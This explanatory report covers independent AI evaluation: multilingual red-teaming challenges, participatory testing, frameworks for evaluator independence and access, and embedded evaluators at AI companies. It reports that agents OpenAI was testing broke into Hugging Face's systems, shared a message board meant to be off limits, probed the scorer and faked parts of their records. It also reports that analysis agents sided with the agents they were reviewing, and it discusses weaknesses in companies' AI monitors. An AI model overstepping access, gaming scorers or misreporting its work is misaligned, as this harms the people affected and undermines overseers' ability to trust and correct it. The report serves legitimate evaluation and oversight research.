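Safeguards may well be weaker outside English, as IMDA infers from the difference between the two rounds, but that difference has other possible explanations. Staff connected with IMDA marked the English answers, while an annotator from each country marked the regional ones, and some annotators may have been stricter. Participants also wrote more freely in their own language. As at DEF CON, the shares count only flagged answers, so they show how often annotators agreed with participants. At one point in its report, IMDA describes one of these figures as a share of all prompts, which would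 make bias look much more common than the data can show.

The scoring rules affected the results too. IMDA reports that 86 percent of the accepted answers took only one prompt, but the rules gave three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three. Some questions also forced the chatbot to choose, for example by asking which of two ethnic groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA suspects the chatbot may just have picked whichever group was named first. Asking again with the order reversed would test this.

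A second challenge in January 2026 fixed some of these problems. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak secret information. They attacked the same seven applications in English and in a regional language, and IMDA counted successes as a share of all attempts. In three of the four groups of attack techniques, the applications leaked more often in the regional languages, though one of these gaps was only a percentage point. In the fourth, they leaked more often in English. This is a better comparison than in 2024, but practice in one language may have helped people in the other.

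*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia, found similar gaps. Models still struggled with risks specific to a culture, and they often failed to tell sensitive material from material that was clearly safe or clearly harmful.

### Which members of a community take part

The participants in Singapore were not a cross-section of their countries. Japan's six came from two universities, a national research centre, the government's AI safety institute and an industry association (University of Tokyo, 2024). In 2026 the partner institutes nominated people in AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. These experts know their languages and cultures far better than a developer in California, but a sociologist can describe caste prejudice without having suffered from it. IMDA acknowledges that small groups of experts may not represent the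 diversity within each country.

People targeted by prejudice can help test language models, but the work can be hard on them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports a study in which 20 people from stereotyped groups spent 45 minutes trying to draw harmful answers out of language models. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. The participants found the work mentally demanding and emotionally taxing, and one asked to stop ten minutes early. A patients' group that asks members who have been suicidal to test a chatbot's answers about suicide would need to plan for this strain, for instance by having a counsellor present and paying people for their time.

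### Design authority and infrastructure authority

Participants can find important failures and still have no say over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) for distinguishing these two kinds of participation.

Power has two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm, and how to mark and analyse the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over what the test runs on, including computers, data, money and access to the models. Suppose the health chatbot's maker invites the patients' group to an open day. The members can ask the chatbot whatever they like, but the company wrote the marking guide and keeps the transcripts. In PAAI's terms, the members have some authority over the test's content but none over its framework, meaning its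 rules. They have no infrastructure authority either.

The other three dimensions are access, adequacy and independence. Access covers the terms on which others provide the resources, such as how long the resources last and who can withdraw them. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to describe. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval.

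Combining the two kinds of power gives four configurations:

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls what it runs on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, at least in part | Others | Kenya in a 2025 test of AI agents |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | Uhura, a test in six African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | SAfriSenti, a South African language project |
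| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in the same test of agents |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Free computer time would help a team in the second row but do little for one in the first, which still couldn't decide what to test.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, reports and code repositories for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers classified each project independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They classified four projects as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence.

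Uhura is the clearest example of a community-designed test that depended on a company it evaluated. Masakhane, an African research community, designed it and translated two existing English tests by hand. It ran them on OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services, using free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published its own results, but OpenAI could have stopped the work by withdrawing the credits.

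Only two projects reached high independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, tested speech recognition with about 20 hours of computing, paid for by a foundation grant. The SAfriSenti team had no outside funding and used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers to label more than 115,000 tweets in five Southern African languages. So a team doesn't always need much money to control its own work. A lack of computers doesn't explain every case of dependence either. Researchers in Barcelona used a single ordinary graphics card to test a model for reading pregnancy scans on images from hospitals in five African countries. The paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting the images but records no African role in the design or analysis.

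No project that controlled its design but not its infrastructure achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues admit that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Some of their sorting also depends on judgement. They treat a foundation's grant as belonging to the evaluator because the foundation can't withdraw it at will during the project, while a company can withdraw free credits. But a foundation can refuse to renew a grant, so an evaluator that hopes for renewal may be careful about what it publishes.

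The sample is only twelve projects, comes entirely from published documents, and excludes projects with too little documentation. Two of the twelve ran no models, but the other ten still include examples of all three configurations. The study is good evidence that these arrangements exist and differ in ways that matter, but weak evidence of how common each one is in Africa.

### Kenya in the joint tests

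The same study covers three tests that government AI institutes ran together between November 2024 and July 2025. These are not civil-society evaluations, but the published reports document unusually well who did what. Adan and colleagues coded the role of each of the ten institutes in each test, producing 29 records.

Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in two joint tests with other institutes. In one, in February 2025, they gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Kenyan staff marked the answers in Kiswahili and wrote that part of the analysis. When asked for something harmful in Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a disclaimer followed by part of the instructions. Singapore led the multilingual work, ran the tests on its own platform and wrote the marking guide.

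In July 2025 Kenya did more when the institutes tested AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. It wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools they needed. France was the only other non-lead institute to contribute new tasks. Kenya's staff co-authored the resulting paper. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its platform and marked them by its own rules, and the records do not show that Kenya had the right to run them again.

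Marking was a weak point in the July test. The software that judged the agents' behaviour disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model used. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the software. Adan and colleagues say their records can't show that this division of work caused the errors.

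Poverty does not fully explain the division of work. Canada, a rich country, translated and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three tests. Western control does not fully explain the division either, since Singapore led part of all three. Canada and Kenya may both have chosen their roles, which would be a sensible way to share the work. Kenya may also have done more than is recorded, because published reports tend to describe the leaders' work in most detail. Adan and colleagues plan to conduct interviews, which could settle this.

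### Do participants have influence?

Critics argue that an institution can invite people in, use their data and credibility, and still make every decision itself. Adan and colleagues call this the "paradox of participation", a term from earlier work by Png. It describes how poorer countries get a formal place in AI governance but no say over money or priorities. At an event with companies present, a developer could claim that the public had tested its chatbot when the public had only answered questions set by others.

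The DEF CON challenge is open to this criticism. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence described its design as an equal partnership between AI companies, the White House and civil society, which did not include the participants. A student who thought the tasks missed the real problem could only skip them. Two of the final report's five authors worked at Cohere and Google, and the companies saw it before publication, although the authors say they did their analysis independently.

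The event still had some value. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) compares six red-teaming exercises, and DEF CON's was the only one in which a company was not testing its own model. Public events can also teach people how AI systems fail, a purpose discussed in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025).

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) give the organisers' fullest reply in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. They argue that companies' own red teams are too uniform and work with categories of harm that the developers made up. They say a national event can recruit far more varied people, partnering with a public body keeps it tied to the public interest, and small firms that can't afford their own red team get their products tested. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence and one works for IMDA, so they are judging their own events. Their paper gives enrolment figures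 for the American exercises but no results.

One of those exercises, in autumn 2024, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They were asked to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get facts wrong, and a film guide reveal spoilers. NIST had chosen these scenarios, so someone worried about software that decides on welfare benefits could take part but could not add it to the tests. The organisers then picked the 30 highest scorers for a second event. Selecting by score rewarded skill at attacking models more than knowledge of any community.

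Singapore's challenge did better because participants voted on the kinds of prejudice to test, and caste and physical appearance were included at their request. Their influence was limited, though, because IMDA grouped all country-specific prejudices into one category, so its figures don't show how the chatbots did on caste alone. IMDA published its method and marking guide for others to use, and reported that India's national AI programme was considering its own exercise in more Indian languages. If that goes ahead, Indian institutions could set the rules themselves.

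### What a group must control

Adan and colleagues turn their framework into conditions that anyone can check against a published report. Each participant should lead on at least one kind of harm, including how to score it. Participants should get the models and computing power directly, on written terms that last for several years. The tasks should reflect risks where the participant lives, and somebody should check automated graders in every language. Participants should be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools and data they helped make. Kenya's role in the July test did not fully meet any of these conditions.

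These conditions are demanding, and some matter more than others. A group that doesn't decide what counts as a failure, or that needs permission to publish, is supplying data to somebody else's evaluation, however many questions it writes. Lasting access matters most to a group that wants to track a system over time, because models change every few months. None of the twelve African projects had all three of a permanent team, its own computers and several years of funding. But a group can make a single finding without any of these, as ProPublica did with the defendants' scores.

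The patients' group could therefore accept the invitation to the open day if it brought its own marking guide, kept a copy of every transcript and needed nobody's approval to publish. It could also put the same questions to the public chatbot from home a month later. Kenya's institute can't repeat its fraud tasks in this way without the tools and a platform to run them on.

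## What can evaluators learn from inside a company?

The patients' group can test the public health chatbot from home, but it can examine incident records or unreleased models only if the company lets it in. Several AI companies admitted outside evaluators in 2026, on terms that varied widely.

### What a company can open

A company can let an evaluator question a model before its release. It can also provide a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the evaluator can see what the model is able to do. It can share the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It can also share checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to help the evaluator work out when an unwanted behavior first appeared.

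Inside a company, evaluators can learn from the model's internals, the training data, the company's own test results and its incident records. Some of the most revealing material is in what staff remember and write to one another. An embedded evaluator, who has continuing access to a company's internal systems, records and staff, may see most of this or only a little.

Suppose the health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller once in every thousand times someone asks. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. If the company shares log-probabilities, which record how likely the model is to produce each possible next word, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous reply without waiting for it to appear. This works only for replies the evaluator thinks to check. To learn whether the company already knew about the problem,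 the evaluator needs its test records or a conversation with the people who ran the tests.

### Three levels of access

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It doesn't define this, except that it may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a specific level of access for each phrase. They use "black-box" more loosely than most people, so their lowest level can include helpful-only models and chains of thought as long as the evaluator can't look inside the model.

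The claims about the health chatbot in this table are illustrations.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | A claim it could check | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("best practice") | Questions and answers, the model's standing instructions, a list of safeguards | Ordinary attempts to get dangerous advice fail | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 ("state of the art") | Some internal values, the ability to retrain the model on the evaluator's data, details of the company's test methods | The model couldn't help a poisoner even if someone removed its safeguards | A large jump in ability |
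| AL3 ("more innovative") | A full view of the model's internals, full test reports and safety data | The company's own tests were sound and its filters work as described | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

AL2 allows more thorough elicitation than AL1 because the evaluator can retrain the model. If the retrained model still gives no useful help with a poison, it is much more likely to lack the ability. AL3 adds the company's test transcripts, which can show whether a low score came from a weak model or from too little effort in testing.

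Deeper access also gives a dishonest or careless evaluator more to leak. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a list of known weaknesses would help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can mostly manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and letting them read the most sensitive documents only on site. Other industries already do this. The evaluator METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

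Evaluators also need time to use their access. The Code treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks. During a longer test, however, the company may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

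These levels are based on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. Nobody has given separate teams AL1, AL2 and AL3 access to the same model and compared what they found, so the levels are more useful for describing access than for predicting how much more evaluators would learn at each one.

### Four levels of assurance

A company could give an evaluator full access to a model's weights but provide the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how far readers can trust their conclusions, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

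At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They might conclude that the health chatbot passed certain tests, assuming that the company supplied the version patients use. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. They could check whether it follows its published policy on releasing new models. Auditors at AAL-3 would rely even less on the company's word, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

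Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading developers in general, and want those with the most advanced models to reach AAL-2 soon. They don't think anyone can carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit yet. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get some of the auditing work.

The two schemes also differ in scope. Charnock and colleagues focus on what a model can do, so their access levels cover the model and documents about it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and read records of how the company makes decisions, because a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. An audit of the health chatbot might be out of date within weeks if the maker changed the model.

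### METR at four companies

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the danger that companies might lose control of their most capable models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to the law firm Neal & Leroy, which advised METR, the evaluators had technical access to each company's models and reviewed confidential information about the models' abilities, behaviour and controls. They wrote a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages on all four. In the private reports METR can criticise details that a company wouldn't want its competitors to read, but the public can't compare those reports with the public one.

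METR looked most closely at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the researcher found weaknesses, but that they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. One employee from each organisation tested the company's internal system for spotting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that an AI's developers didn't intend. METR published the results on 22 October and reported several new vulnerabilities.

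No outsider could have run either test, because the software exists only inside the companies. But the tests were small, so they are weak evidence that no other weaknesses exist.

### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, describe how they reconstructed the attack from inside OpenAI.

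On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they cooperated. OpenAI had asked for the one about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI had handled its own investigation. It also covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had said that agents used similar message boards from May.

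OpenAI gave the evaluators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, mostly fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work with their reasoning intact. The evaluators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also couldn't question the unreleased model that made up about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

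The evaluators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked more than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could see the break-in, but only someone with access to the agents' reasoning could say much about why it happened.

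OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the evaluators back twice, for six days in all. The extra visits mattered a lot because OpenAI had selected the first transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of intrusion, and almost every agent in a sample like that will look like an intruder. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The evaluators then drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board. With only the first batch, they couldn't have shown that hundreds of agents used the board without joining the attack.

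Wijk and colleagues were less sure of their reading of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often sided with the agents they were reading about. The researchers couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had misled them deliberately. Some of the original agents had also faked small parts of their own records.

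OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. It also commented on the draft, and the evaluators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In return, they stated at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text, and wrote that it had not. One marked redaction concerns how the unreleased model was trained and used, which is closely related to a question the agreement excluded.

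The report is therefore good evidence about what happened in those few days. Readers can't learn from it whether similar incidents were common at OpenAI, because the evaluators had agreed not to look into that.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but it can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object in public without revealing what was removed.

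Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally intends to share relevant details when the stakes justify it. The six are also walled off from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

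Most evaluators will get less than this. Anthropic's lowest tier covers narrow investigations, and the evaluator needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is on this tier, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is on the highest tier, which has similar publishing rights and adds employee-like access.

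The tier affects how readers can interpret the results. Readers of a favourable SecureBio review can't know whether Anthropic would have approved a harsh one. If METR finds something bad, the company can remove details but can't keep the finding secret. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

These terms came out of hard bargaining. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared the evaluators would reveal trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

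Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of large banks, where regulators station examiners permanently because outsiders can't see risks building up. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He added that people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee, so some will go unread. The Hugging Face investigators had the same problem with a few days of records from one incident.

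### Checking a company's argument

An evaluator with inside information can also check a company's published reasoning. Anthropic's risk reports include a section on the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the February report and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

One piece of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about how its staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had found that people tend to misjudge their own answers to such questions. METR added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

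Anthropic had published only a summary of the survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's case also relied on unpublished research tests and on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the public report.

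In May, METR found that the evidence didn't establish Anthropic's conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. On 5 November METR published its review of the same section in the August report. Less than two weeks later, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, described concern over a recent report, apparently this one, that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. Researchers worried that leading companies might be close to having AI build more powerful models by itself. Outsiders can measure how well a public model writes code, but this doesn't show how much faster a company's own researchers are working.

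### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes the terms at length. The comparison below covers those terms and the year's earlier arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | What they could examine | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | One researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic | Models and confidential information on abilities and controls | A private report for each company and a joint public one |
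| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (monitoring) | Two people, three weeks | OpenAI's internal monitoring system | Findings made public in October |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Three people, six days | Transcripts, messages and nine researchers, on seven questions | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Much the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | Narrow redactions, no veto |
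| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring and approved staff | Two reports, with confidential details removed |
| METR at OpenAI (November) | METR staff, one training run to begin with | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with confidential details removed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests and selected models | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
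| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire researchers working at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo will test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It has split this into four claims: training did not reward such behaviour, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can check the first claim only with training records. For the third, it will need more than the "flagged behaviors" that OpenAI has promised for the first stage, because it can't learn what OpenAI's monitors missed by seeing only the cases they caught. A random sample of unflagged cases would help, as the broader set of transcripts did in the Hugging Face investigation.

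METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce is checking the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training.

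Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix undesired behaviour, which thezvi says looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers, so it shouldn't count as a fourth independent evaluation.

### What the companies say and what critics want

OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments confirm safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the new access lets assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", and that the work supports its commitments under the White House accord.

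The strongest reason for limiting access is that trade secrets and safety evidence are often the same information. How a company trained a model may explain why the model deceives people, and may also be what a competitor most wants to know. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

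Critics mostly compare the terms with the "employee-like access" for outside evaluators that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had since dismissed, called that promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms support much of the criticism.

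Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's descriptions, which mention conversations with researchers for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR's first assessment or for Goodfire. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. That helps when Apollo knows whom to ask for, but it does little for an engineer who wants to report something without a manager finding out.

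Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read the messages OpenAI's staff send one another on Slack. Companies write safety documents knowing that evaluators will read them. If someone at the health chatbot's maker suggested skipping a test to meet a launch date, the remark would more likely appear in a chat message than in the official record.

An evaluation with narrow terms can still be useful. METR may learn more by studying one training run closely than by glancing at ten, and if it finds serious misbehaviour there, the finding will be valid whatever the scope. A clean result is harder to use, because it would provide little evidence about OpenAI's other models and none about whether the company acts on its own warnings. To study a company's conduct rather than one model, an evaluator has to be able to follow evidence into parts of the company that nobody listed beforehand.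 METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes much closer to allowing this than any of OpenAI's four, because METR's staff start with general access and Anthropic lists the exceptions.

As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The closest is a second assessment by Transluce, which both sides intend to start in early 2027 and which would last about eight weeks. It would include information on how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models.

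## What makes an evaluator independent?

An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. METR takes no money from AI companies, while Apollo Research asks them to pay the market rate for its work. OpenAI has accepted both as independent assessors.

### Five kinds of dependence

Suppose the patients' group grows into a small organisation that tests health chatbots full time. The chatbot's maker could gain ownership or control by buying into the organisation, appointing people to its board or supplying most of its income. Individuals could also have personal ties to the maker. One of the nurses might own shares in the company, be married to its chief engineer or hope to work there. The maker might also influence the method, for instance by supplying the questions, or have editorial control, which is the power to decide what the report says and whether it is published.

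Even without any of these, the organisation may depend on future access. It will want to test next year's chatbot before release, and only the maker can allow that. The nurses know they might not be invited back after a harsh report, so the maker doesn't need to threaten them. Adan and colleagues cite an argument by Meredith Whittaker, who studies the power of technology companies, that researchers who rely on the industry's resources feel this pressure even when nobody censors them.

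Disclosure remedies some of these problems better than others. Readers can allow for a nurse's shares in the maker if they know about them, but they can't allow for a criticism that she softened, perhaps without noticing, to stay on good terms with the company.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard, sets five kinds of conditions and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. It applies to each evaluation separately, so an organisation could meet it in one project and fall short in the next.

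The evaluator needs access to the system. At a minimum, it must be able to ask the system any question, and ideally it should also be able to examine the model's internals. A chatbot maker that let the nurses evaluating its product ask only approved questions would fail this condition.

It needs resources, meaning enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time, which SecureBio did not have with OpenAI's Astra.

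An independent evaluator needs analytic autonomy, meaning that it decides the evaluation's scope and methods and how to present the results. AEF-1 also requires that the company whose system is being tested "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".

An independent evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The checklist includes questions about these, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

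Finally, it must be open about its methods, so that readers can judge how much the results support.

METR used the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report, Transluce adopted the standard for an evaluation of how models handle mental health, and SecureBio has included it in its published principles. Conrad Stosz of Transluce is the standard's lead author, and METR contributed to it, according to its *Careers* page. This is normal for a young standard, but it means that the evaluators adopting it so far have mostly accepted rules that they or their colleagues wrote.

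### The checklist in use

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The table compares AEF-1's conditions with METR's disclosures about its staff and with the accounts of the assessment in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

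| Condition | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Access | Internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff |
| Resources | Data supplied over about 11 weeks |
| Analytic autonomy | Anthropic says METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions |
| Conflicts of interest | "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic |
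| Openness about method | Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates |

Anthropic gave METR unusually good access. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote that it "redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. METR could therefore reach its own conclusion but couldn't show readers all the evidence for it.

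The "No" was correct, because the evaluator did not work for both organisations at once. But the checklist has no question about job discussions, and most patients would want to know if one of the nurses were discussing a job with the chatbot's maker while she marked its answers.

### The five conditions for evaluators inside companies

The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026 goes further than AEF-1, because an evaluator with a desk inside a company learns more and may come under more pressure. It asks the companies to meet five conditions:

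1. Companies should rely on evaluators that have full editorial control and that disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company should own or govern such an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings.
2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
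3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board directly. The company may ask for redactions only within a time limit and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
4. The company should not retaliate, for example with lawsuits, against evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions. Evaluators also need funding that will continue in that case.
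5. Evaluators should have the access of the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to staff one to one.

AEF-1 requires at least that evaluators can ask a system anything, whereas the letter calls for them to see what senior risk staff see and to reduce conflicts of interest as well as disclose them. The letter's protection against retaliation addresses some of the pressure of depending on future access, but it doesn't require a company to invite a critical evaluator back. A company could decline to renew an agreement without suing anyone or giving a reason.

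The rule on redactions also gives companies considerable discretion. Both of Anthropic's reasons for its November redactions could fit the letter's categories, since one concerns commercial secrets and the other arguably concerns public safety. An evaluator could work under all five conditions and still publish a conclusion that outsiders can't check.

### Shared donors and staff

In an essay of 28 November 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members are not independent. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. He asks how people would react if the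 companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money paid for the inspectors.

His examples include Page Hedley and Rajiv Dattani. Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Dattani is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers had done 68 percent of them internally. The same few outside evaluators kept appearing, and their funding came from a small set of recurring philanthropies, companies and governments. This funding was more concentrated than would be expected by chance, and some of it came from the developers themselves. The study covers only disclosed funding ties.

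Consistent with this, METR thanks Longview's pooled funds, among many other supporters, on its *About METR* page. Longview used to employ Hedley, so two evaluators in the same Forum have links to one philanthropy. METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, so it doesn't depend on only one movement.

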